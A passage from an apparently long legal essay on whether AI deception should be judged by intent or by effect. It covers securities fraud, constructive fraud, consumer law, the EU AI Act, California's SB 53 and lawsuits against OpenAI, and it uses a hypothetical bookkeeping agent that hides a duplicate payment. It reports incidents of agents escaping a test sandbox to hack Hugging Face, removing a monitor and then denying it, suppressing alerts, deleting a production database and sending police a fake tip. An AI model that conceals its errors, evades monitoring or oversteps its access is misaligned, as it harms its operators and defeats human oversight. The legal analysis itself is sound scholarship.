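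The SEC sued under Rule 10b-5 and under section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which applies to sellers and has three clauses. The Court interpreted each one separately:

- Clause 1 prohibits using "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud". It requires scienter, because people devise schemes knowingly.
- Clause 2 prohibits obtaining money or property through an untrue statement of a material fact, or through an omission that makes a statement misleading. It does not require scienter, because nothing in the wording refers to a state of mind.
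- Clause 3 prohibits any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit" on the buyer. It does not require scienter, because the wording concerns the effect on investors.

An early draft of section 17(a) applied only to people who acted "willfully", but Congress deleted the word. The SEC argued that the deletion showed that Congress had rejected scienter for all three clauses. The Court thought it equally plausible that Congress had found the word redundant in clause 1 and unwanted in the others.

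Rule 10b-5 contains almost the same three clauses, but the Court required scienter for all of them. The SEC wrote that rule under a different statute, which prohibits "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and a regulator's rule can't go further than the statute that authorizes it. A seller's careless misstatement can therefore break section 17(a) without breaking Rule 10b-5. The Court declined to consider whether this was good policy.

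Dropping scienter does not make the seller liable for every false statement. *Aaron* left negligence as the standard under clauses 2 and 3, according to *Culpability in Implied Private Actions Under § 17(a)*, so a seller who took reasonable care should be safe, though UPC would not have been. The ruling on Rule 10b-5 did not help Aaron himself, because the trial judge had found that he knew the statements were false and intentionally let them continue. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment against him on that basis in *Securities And Exchange Commission v. Peter E. Aaron*.

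### Constructive fraud

Creditors who want to undo a debtor's transfer can also either prove intent or use a test that doesn't require it. To prove that the debtor actually intended to hinder them, they usually rely on badges of fraud. In the early twentieth century, American courts gave these badges very different weight from state to state. The Uniform Law Commission responded in 1918 with a model law under which certain combinations of facts conclusively established fraud, whatever the debtor had intended. The current Uniform Voidable Transactions Act keeps this approach, known as constructive fraud.

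The creditor must show that the debtor did not receive "reasonably equivalent value" for the property, and that one of these was true of the debtor's finances:

- The debtor was insolvent, or became insolvent because of the transfer.
- The transfer left a business with unreasonably few assets for what it was doing or about to do.
- The debtor intended to take on debts too large to repay on time, or believed or should have believed that this would happen.

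Only people who were already creditors at the time can rely on insolvency, but the other two grounds also protect later creditors. The words "should have believed" make the last ground objective, so a debtor can't defeat the claim by showing that they sincerely expected to repay everyone.

Suppose a baker with assets of $100,000 and debts of $80,000 sells her son a $40,000 van for $5,000. She now has $65,000, which is less than she owes, and her existing creditors can challenge the sale even if she had forgotten about the debts. If her son acted in good faith, he gets credit for the $5,000. If he had paid the full $40,000, the sale would have left her creditors no worse off, and they would have had to prove actual intent. Even then, the sale would have stood if he had bought the van in good faith.

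The sale would be constructive fraud even if the baker had announced it in the local newspaper, because the test is whether creditors have less property to claim, not whether anybody holds a false belief. It is therefore a better model for the agent's second payment than for its deletion. If the owner's company was insolvent when the agent paid the $4,000 invoice again, its creditors could try to recover the money from the supplier, whether or not the agent then hid the payment, because the company received nothing for it.

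### Audience, materiality and a baseline

Any test that judges deception by its effect must specify whose point of view counts, because the same words affect different people differently. An accountant may read "the books balance" in its narrow technical sense, while the owner will probably take it to mean that nothing is wrong. Consumer law uses the reasonable or average consumer, and section 17(a) refers to the buyer of the securities. Even constructive fraud law takes the creditors' point of view when it values what the debtor received, so a son's love and affection do not count as payment for a van.

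Materiality then excludes false beliefs that don't affect what a person does. If the agent reported that it had paid a bill on Tuesday when it had paid on Monday, the owner would be wrong about the day but would probably not do anything differently.

Judging omissions also requires a baseline for what somebody should have disclosed, since every statement leaves out nearly everything. Under the FTC's test, an omission is deceptive only if it leaves a false impression that comes from what the seller said or from the sale itself, so leaving out useful information is not enough. For example, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. In a case against a car dealer, Peacock Buick, the FTC reasoned that buyers who pay close to the list price for a recent used car will assume that nobody has used it in a way that damages its value, so the dealer had to disclose any such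 use. But the FTC dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because nobody had proved that tourists assumed local people had made them by hand.

European Union law lists part of the baseline. When a trader invites consumers to buy something, the price, the main characteristics, the trader's identity and any right to cancel count as material unless they are obvious from the context. Judges also consider how much space or time the medium allows. Section 17(a) uses a narrower baseline, under which the seller must include whatever is necessary to keep the statements already made from misleading.

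### Where intent returns

Laws that don't require proof of intent often provide milder remedies. The FTC can ask a court to prohibit a deceptive practice, and the baker's creditors can recover what the van was worth without anyone punishing her. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in an earlier case it discussed in *Aaron*. An investment adviser had been buying shares, recommending them to clients as long-term investments, and selling his own as soon as the price rose. The SEC did not have to prove that he meant to defraud anyone, partly because it wanted only the "mild prophylactic" of making him disclose his trades.

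EU law is tougher, and UPC faced a fine under it for a typing error. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gave harmed consumers the right to seek remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. For widespread infringements that national authorities tackle together, it requires the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. The directive does not make either rule depend on intent.

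Intent can still affect the size of the penalty. The CJEU said in Szabó's case that national authorities could consider whether a practice was intentional when choosing a sanction. The 2019 criteria for penalties include the gravity of the infringement, the trader's profit from it and any earlier infringements. They don't mention intent, but they allow for "other aggravating or mitigating factors". In the United States, intent can also affect whether a court grants an injunction. An injunction under clauses 2 and 3 of section 17(a) doesn't require scienter, but the SEC must show that the defendant may offend again, and deliberately misleading investors is stronger evidence of that than making a mistake.

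Intent is also useful evidence of effect. The FTC presumes that consumers can reasonably understand a claim the way the seller intended. It also presumes that omitted information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary buyers would need it. These presumptions are sensible because advertisers usually know their customers well. They are harder to justify for an AI agent, even one with a demonstrable aim, unless somebody has shown that it predicts its readers' reactions accurately.

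Some claims are about the speaker's state of mind. A shop that advertises a cheap television in order to sell customers a more expensive one deceives them because it never really wanted to sell the cheap one. The FTC can also act against a seller for stating an opinion it does not honestly hold. If a chatbot told a customer that it "honestly thought" the more expensive television was better, this part of the test would again raise the question of what the chatbot believes. The FTC could avoid that question by showing that customers would take the opinion as a statement of fact about the televisions.

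### A chatbot that misstates a refund policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a good example of what an effect-based test does well. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week, and got no refund.

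The British Columbia tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof of a failure to take reasonable care, reliance and loss. The case would be simpler under the FTC's test. The chatbot made an explicit claim about cost, which the FTC would presume to be material and a reasonable customer would believe. The link would probably not protect the airline from liability. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

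The EU directive would lead to the same result, because the chatbot's answer concerned the price and the customer's rights, and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Air Canada could not defend itself by pointing to the correct page on its website, just as UPC could not defend itself by pointing to other sources Szabó could have checked.

Neither consumer test depends on what the chatbot knew or whether the airline was careless. This could matter a great deal for language models, because their answers vary. An airline might test its chatbot thoroughly, and the chatbot might still give one customer in ten thousand the wrong answer. The airline could well defeat a negligence claim, but in the EU it would still have misled that customer.

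### An agent that misleads its own operator

These rules fit the bookkeeping agent badly. Consumer law is written for cases where a business misleads its customers, but in the original example the owner runs the agent himself, so it misleads its own operator. The closest thing to a business with a customer is the developer that sold the agent. If the developer advertised accurate bookkeeping, the FTC could examine that claim in the ordinary way. But the monthly report is the work the owner bought the agent to do, not an advertisement or an answer from a seller.

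The EU directive excludes the owner because it defines a consumer as a human being acting outside his trade or business, and the owner is keeping his company's accounts. The directive also leaves dealings between traders to national law. The FTC's test allows for professional audiences such as doctors, but it requires a standard for what a reasonable member of the audience would believe, and nobody has settled one for people who operate AI agents. The owner could check the agent's work, since he has the bank statement and can open the log. Szabó did not have to check what UPC told him because consumers are the weaker party, but supervising the agent is arguably part of the owner's job. If he has to check every entry, though, the agent might save him little work.

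Materiality is less of a problem, at least in the United States. The FTC also counts effects on conduct other than buying, and once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. The owner would have asked the supplier for his $4,000 back if he had known about the second payment.

The hardest part is setting the baseline for what an agent should report. Buyers of used cars have shared expectations, which the FTC can investigate. An agent may take thousands of small steps in a month, including deleting real duplicates, and a report that listed them all would be useless. What the report should include depends largely on the owner's instructions. If he told the agent not to bother him with small discrepancies, he might not want to hear about a missing $4. He would presumably still want to hear about a missing $4,000, but consumer law has no rule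 for how large a discrepancy between those amounts must be before the agent should report it.

Even a finding of deception would achieve little, because the usual order requires a business to stop misleading its customers, and in this case the agent misled the person using it.

The rules work better if the accountancy firm runs the agent and sends the owner its report, because the firm is then making a statement to a client. A reasonable client would understand "the books balance" to mean that no money was missing, and the FTC's conditions could be met without anyone establishing why the agent deleted the entry. The EU directive would still not apply, because the client is a business. If the client were a retired teacher who paid the firm to manage his household bills, it would apply, even if the deletion, the report and the loss were the same. That distinction makes sense in a law designed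 to protect people who are weaker than the businesses they deal with, but it has nothing to do with whether the agent concealed a payment.

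## How do AI laws and lawsuits deal with deception by AI systems?

Legislators have recently passed laws about deception by AI systems themselves. Two of these laws, in the European Union and California, apply only where serious harm is possible, and the wording of both could require a regulator to decide what a system was aiming at. State attorneys general have sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for misleading the public. Their complaints also apply words like "deceive" and "feign" to the company's models, although software can't be a defendant.

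### Purpose and effect in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, makes it illegal to sell, supply or use an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions:

- The objective or the effect of the techniques is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
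- The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Unlike the EU's consumer directive, the ban does not depend on whether the victim is a consumer, so it could protect the owner of the small company as well as the retired teacher.

Since an effect is enough, nobody needs to have wanted to distort the victim's behaviour. But the technique must be purposeful, and the article doesn't specify whose purpose counts. On a literal reading, the AI system deploys the technique, so a regulator would have to establish the software's purpose. It makes more sense to look at the purpose of the provider, which developed the system, or the deployer, which uses it. If a company designs a shopping assistant to claim falsely that stock is running out, the technique is purposeful even if the company thought the claim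 harmless. A lawyer could also argue that "purposefully" qualifies only "manipulative", in which case a deceptive technique needs no purpose.

Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports looking at people's intentions. It mentions those of the provider and the deployer, though neither needs to have intended significant harm. It also warns against presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer could not reasonably have foreseen. By implication, a regulator may sometimes presume that intention when the cause lies inside the system, as it does for the bookkeeping agent's deletion. *Sandstrom* rules out such a presumption in an American criminal trial, but the Act's penalty is an administrative fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

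The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 go further. They cover manipulative techniques that a system learns from its training, without requiring proof that the provider or deployer wanted it to use them. On this reading, "purposefully" describes how a technique works rather than what anybody planned. The ban can then be used against software whose aims are unknown, though this is far from the word's usual meaning.

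The ban probably wouldn't cover the bookkeeping agent in any case, because a $4,000 loss may not be significant harm and a single deletion is unlikely to count as a technique.

### When California developers must report a deceptive model

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to report some deception by AI models but does not prohibit it. The law covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators just before they voted.

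Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is deception by a model, and it has five conditions:

- The model "uses deceptive techniques". SB 53 does not define this phrase. On the traditional definition of deception, the developer would need to find that the model intended to cause a false belief. On Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition, a report that misled the developer would be enough.
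- It uses them "against the frontier developer". This depends on who was misled, which is usually easy to establish. If the bookkeeping agent misled only the owner, its developer would have nothing to report.
- It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The natural reading is that subversion was the model's purpose, so this condition most clearly requires a finding about its aims. "To" can also introduce a mere result, but that is a less common use.
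- This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The purpose that matters here belongs to the people who designed the test, and an investigator can ask them.
- It happens in a way that shows a materially increased "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's aims are relevant evidence, since a model that hides things deliberately is probably more dangerous than one that does so by accident, but the condition itself concerns risk.

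The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied it shows how much depends on the third condition. The agent was doing routine work, not taking a test, and its denial was false. But it removed the monitor before it said anything, so the removal did not require deception. The denial would have subverted OpenAI's monitoring only by delaying discovery of the removal. It is also unclear whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

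If the law requires a finding about the model's aims, the 15-day reporting period may never start. It begins when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that can't explain its model's behaviour could argue that it has not discovered one. A better reading would require a report whenever false or missing information from a model weakened the developer's controls, whatever the explanation, if the risk condition was also met. A mistaken report would do little harm, because it is not a criminal accusation and is exempt from the state's public records law.

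The definition of catastrophic risk deals with the problem of intent differently. It covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The list expressly includes theft by false pretences, which normally requires an intent to defraud. A regulator therefore has to imagine a person doing what the model did and decide whether that person would be guilty.

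This avoids any claim about the model's mind, but the imaginary person still needs a state of mind, which the conduct alone does not establish. A regulator will probably infer one from common knowledge about people, which could make innocent conduct look guilty, as with the bookkeeping agent's deletion. That error may be acceptable in a law about preparing for disasters, since a false payment request does the same damage whatever explains it. The same method would be a poor way to decide whether a particular model had defrauded someone.

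SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements to the public about catastrophic risk from their models. A late amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so the exemption does not cover a sincere but careless statement, or a plausible one that the developer knew was false.

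### The Hugging Face breach

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the test.

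The state said that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law lists evading a developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight as catastrophic risks. But unless the model has deceived its developer, an incident meets the threshold only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the theft of some test answers caused none of these.

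That left the category for deceptive models, which fits the breach badly. A model can subvert a developer's controls by leaving a sealed environment without misleading the developer. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials. If that deceived anything, it was Hugging Face's login system, and SB 53 counts only deception against the developer. It is also unclear whether the exception for evaluations applies, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

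An earlier version of the bill might have covered more incidents. According to the committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, criticised Newsom for vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was itself asking for stricter rules.

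New York's legislature had tried wording that does not mention deception. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model's autonomous behavior as a safety incident if no user had requested it and it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The original wording would have suited the Hugging Face breach better, because an investigator can compare what the agents did with what users requested. It would have been less helpful with the bookkeeping agent, because the owner asked for a ledger that reconciled and got one.

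### No defence of autonomy

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule.

AB 316 does not create new liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. If the owner sued the accountancy firm in California, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. But the owner would still have to prove that the firm was negligent or committed fraud. AB 316 prevents a company from shifting blame to software, but it does not attribute the software's intent to the company.

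### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state can win without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

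One of the two main accusations of deception in California's complaint against OpenAI concerns the company's promises. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it had strong safeguards while deliberately leaving them out or removing them when it trained and experimented with its models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the breach, that its agents had escaped.

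The other concerns how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. The company allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Whether the difference was deceptive depends on what the disclosures implied. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list, it told a half-truth. If it presented them as examples, readers had less reason to think there were no others, and the state would need to show that silence about the rest was misleading. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents.

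The complaint similarly alleges that the models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" and often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. Taken literally, an attempt to deceive requires an intention, and nobody has established one. But the state's case doesn't depend on proving one. If OpenAI promised the public that it could monitor its models, and the models regularly defeated the monitoring, the promise was misleading whether the models were hiding something or persisting with a task when they should have stopped.

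Bonta's argument depends more on what OpenAI knew than on any intent the models had. He calls the breach foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The complaint also describes the models as unpredictable, which is consistent with this argument because a developer can foresee harm without knowing exactly what form it will take. Bathaee worried that opaque systems would defeat tests of foreseeability, but that worry is weaker when a developer has already seen its systems misbehave.

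Much of the state's evidence about the models comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that the complaint cites the company's disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as a report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI can use the same documents in its defence to argue that it was not hiding these problems. Developers would also disclose less if courts punished them for their disclosures. Bonta's allegation about the incidents OpenAI did not disclose avoids that problem.

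OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its technical report on the breach, an independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards and a framework for disclosing further incidents. The statement Smalley quotes does not address the figures of 80 and 27.

The state wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of money that people lost, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has found that OpenAI misled anyone about its safeguards, or that its models tried to deceive their monitors.

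### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's lawsuit, filed on 1 June 2026, concerns ChatGPT rather than experimental agents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PPC Land (2026), its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. To establish fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida must prove that a defendant knew a statement was false and meant people to act on it.

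OpenAI's alleged deception is mainly in its advertising. The company promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and the complaint objects that the adverts did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. One campaign showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, including keeping the business records. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT could update spreadsheets "with new financial data". If the small company's owner had bought his bookkeeping agent after seeing claims like these, he would have a better complaint about the adverts than about the monthly report.

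These facts support the claim for deceptive trade practices, which depends on whether the adverts were likely to mislead reasonable people. They are weaker evidence of fraudulent misrepresentation, because Florida would have to show that Altman knew a particular statement about ChatGPT was false. He described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but he could answer that he believed it, or that nobody would take it literally. The complaint also quotes a board member who told *The New Yorker* that Altman was "unconstrained by truth", but that is an allegation about his character and doesn't show what he knew about ChatGPT.

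In its claims about ChatGPT itself, Florida's complaint mostly alleges mistakes. It cites a study in which about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. A chatbot can be unreliable without being deceptive, and Florida argues that OpenAI misled people by promising reliability. But the complaint also calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. A person who feigns compassion knows that it is false, and nobody has the kind of evidence needed to attribute that knowledge to ChatGPT.

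Florida does not need to prove that ChatGPT itself intended to deceive, because the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI designed it to hold human-like conversations and to keep getting better at imitating people. If the state proves that OpenAI wanted children to mistake this imitation for real affection, the deception would be the company's, much as Michael Coscia's trading program carried out his plan. If OpenAI only wanted a pleasant chatbot, the state could still argue that the effect on children was misleading, but its fraud case would be much weaker.

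Boone counts at least eight states with lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on its users. OpenAI responded to those suits in October by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida's and California's claims are allegations, not findings.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejects language that treats agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out an instruction, people don't ask "what do we do about the tool?" *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as adding that "audit trails tell the real story". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control,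 those trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

That is not always true. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, which had explicit safety rules. In April 2026, while trying to fix a problem with its credentials, it deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Afterwards it wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken. The audit trail would show an agent disobeying its instructions with access that people had given it. (The confession is no better as evidence of what the agent had been aiming at than a denial would have been. A model can produce either because that is what usually follows an accusation.)

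Ferguson's conclusion can still hold in this example, because somebody chose the agent's access and decided that it needed no approval. He can also ignore an agent's intent, since the FTC's test of deception doesn't require it, but a prosecutor trying to prove fraud has to show intent.

Ferguson has not held developers responsible for everything their tools produce. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC later set aside its order against Rytr. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC explained that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing, or that it knew or had reason to know that its users would break the law. On the same day as his dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its own AI could do.

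The developer's knowledge therefore matters again when a customer uses its product to deceive other people. This rule is less helpful when an agent misleads people without any customer wanting it to, because there is no unlawful plan for the developer to know about. DoNotPay is then the better comparison, and the FTC would look at what the developer had promised.

A proposed FTC policy statement also focuses on promises. In it, the FTC describes how companies could deceive consumers, who expect accuracy and objectivity, by distorting their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The undisclosed purpose is the company's, so the FTC would not need to decide what the model believed.

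Ferguson's remarks are not law, but the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

### Where intent still blocks a case

Prosecutors have fewer options than consumer regulators. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. If OpenAI's staff did not intend the Hugging Face break-in, and the law doesn't recognise an agent's intention, the statute may apply to nobody. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*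 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable".

Members of Congress have proposed liability rules that do not require a finding about an agent's aims. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

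The two proposals would treat deception differently. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who did that knowingly could face criminal charges. The Hawley and Murphy bill is about hacking, so it would not cover a model that misled the police without hacking anything. Trahan's draft could cover the tip if it caused harm, for example by sending officers to an innocent person's home, and it would not require proof that the model knew the tip was false.

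## Should concealment by an AI system be judged by its effect alone?

Some philosophers and researchers want to judge AI systems by their effects, as consumer law judges businesses. A rule for concealment modelled on Representative Trahan's draft would make the accountancy firm or the developer pay whenever an AI agent kept important information from a client, whether the agent was hiding a loss or tidying a ledger. Critics object that judging by effects treats a cover-up the same as a faulty clean-up routine.

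### The argument for an effect-based test

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can prove what an AI system intended.
2. The victim's loss is the same whatever the system intended.
3. The companies that develop and use AI systems can reduce the risk, and will do more to reduce it if they have to pay.

Tarsney (2024), the main philosophical defender of an effect-based test, expects in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that people will keep disagreeing about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. Even if everyone agreed that they do, it would be hard to tell which ones a particular system had, because people lack the intuitive grasp of AI that they have of one another. But the premise that nobody can prove intent is too strong. Tarsney thought researchers might agree within a few years on how to find out what a language model believes, although finding out what it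 wants looked harder. Rerunning an agent with one fact changed can also provide evidence of functional intent. The premise is safer as a claim about cost, since hiring an expert to rerun the bookkeeping agent a thousand times could easily cost more than the $4,000 the owner lost.

The premise about the victim's loss is the most intuitive of the three. Tarsney writes that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Shkolnikov, who warns against inferring a deceptive mechanism from a misleading output, agrees about the harm, noting that even old poker-playing computers hurt gamblers. But equal losses don't imply equal fault. A careless driver and a murderer may each kill someone, but the law punishes the murderer far more severely. The premise therefore supports equal compensation for the victim, but not equal punishment.

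The premise about reducing risk is true of some precautions. The accountancy firm could require a person to approve every deletion, or have an ordinary program compare the ledger with the bank statement each night. It is harder to stop an agent from writing misleading reports, partly because researchers seldom measure the relevant kinds of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test whether a model makes things up, but only 18% test whether it leaves things out. Three touch on true but misleading statements, and none focuses on them. A developer could therefore sell an agent that does well on nearly all these tests but still deletes a payment and truthfully reports that the books balance.

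### What counts as an effect?

Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it.

Suppose that before the monthly report arrives, the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that money has gone missing. After reading that the books balance, he puts it at 2%. If he had the bank statement, the agent's log and a free afternoon, he would put it at 99%. The report has moved him from 89 percentage points away from his considered view to 97 points away, so it is deceptive on this definition. (The definition needs a small change to fit the example, because Tarsney has public information in mind and a bank statement is private.)

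Tarsney rejects judging concealment by whether readers end up with true beliefs, because that test would allow AI systems to mislead people for their own good. A system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to preserve people's well-founded belief that vaccines are generally safe. A bookkeeping agent could likewise hide an alarming but harmless discrepancy so that the owner kept believing, correctly, that his company was solvent. Under semi-ideal conditions, the owner decides for himself what the discrepancy means.

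Nobody can put every reader through semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that evaluating one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale". *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, is more practical. An auditor looks for claims that conflict with the evidence behind them or express more certainty than it supports. Regardless of what the system intended, such a claim counts as deception if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides.

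### Whose liberty?

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the best reason for requiring proof of a person's actual state of mind is that it protects liberty. Their main example is *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Justice Kagan explained that people who fear a legal mistake, or just the expense of a lawsuit, will avoid saying things they have every right to say. Requiring a guilty state of mind lets some harmful speech go unpunished to protect lawful speech. AI programs have no liberty to protect and, as Ayres and Balkin put it, "cannot be chilled".

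That is true of the programs, but the people who use them may have to pay the damages. Suppose a reporter uses an AI system to summarise court records about a mayor. If the reporter makes a mistake in her own words, the mayor must prove actual malice. If she publishes a mistake the system made, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether she took reasonable steps to check it, so she loses some legal protection by using software. They could reply that checking a summary before publishing it is not much to ask. But this reply supports a negligence test, which protects a reporter who checked carefully, rather than a test of effect alone, which would hold her liable anyway. The liberty argument therefore supports an objective standard but doesn't show that effect should be enough.

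Ayres and Balkin consider the people who receive AI speech, since American law also protects the right to hear ideas and information. They argue that the level of protection is generally the same whether a court considers speakers or listeners. For example, a deliberate lie about a public figure gets no extra protection even if people want to hear it.

A deliberate lie is an easy case, though. The actual malice rule also protects honest mistakes, and readers benefit because journalists publish more. If a developer had to pay for every misleading answer about a politician, its cheapest precaution would be to make the model refuse to discuss politicians. Readers would then lose the accurate answers along with the misleading ones. This possibility, which Ayres and Balkin do not address, is a good reason not to apply a pure effect-based test to public debate.

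The bookkeeping report is different because it isn't part of any public debate, the firm is selling a service, and the only reader wants accurate figures. Making the firm pay for misleading him would do little to restrict anyone's liberty.

### Four versions of the bookkeeping agent

The results of an effect-based test depend on how it handles failed attempts at concealment and careless readers. In each of these versions, the accountancy firm runs the agent, which has paid the $4,000 invoice twice.

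- The hider deletes the second entry because that keeps the owner from finding the error, and reports that the books balance.
- The tidier runs a routine clean-up that deletes any entry resembling an earlier one. It makes the same deletion and writes the same report.
- The thwarted hider deletes the entry for the same reason as the hider, but the accounting software restores it from a backup. The owner sees both payments before he reads the report.
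- The plain reporter deletes nothing and writes, "Invoice 118, $4,000: paid in full on 3 May and again on 5 May." The owner reads this in a hurry and thinks that the company paid in two instalments.

The effect-based test here is whether the agent misled the owner, or was likely to mislead a reasonable person in his position, about something that matters to him. The functional-intent test is whether the agent would have acted differently if its conduct could not affect what the owner believed or did. The negligence test is whether the firm took reasonable care. The verdicts come from applying these tests to invented facts, and are not rulings or the conclusions of scholars who defend the tests.

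| Version | Effect-based test | Functional-intent test | Negligence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hider | Misleading | Concealment. It would have left the entry alone. | Depends on whether a reasonable firm would have tested for this or restricted deletions |
| The tidier | Misleading | Not concealment. It would have deleted the entry anyway. | The firm is probably liable, because it could easily have foreseen that the clean-up would delete real payments. |
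| The thwarted hider | Not misleading if the backup reliably restores deleted entries. If it worked only by luck, the deletion was still likely to mislead. | Attempted concealment | No claim for damages, because the deletion caused no loss. A reliable backup is also evidence of care. |
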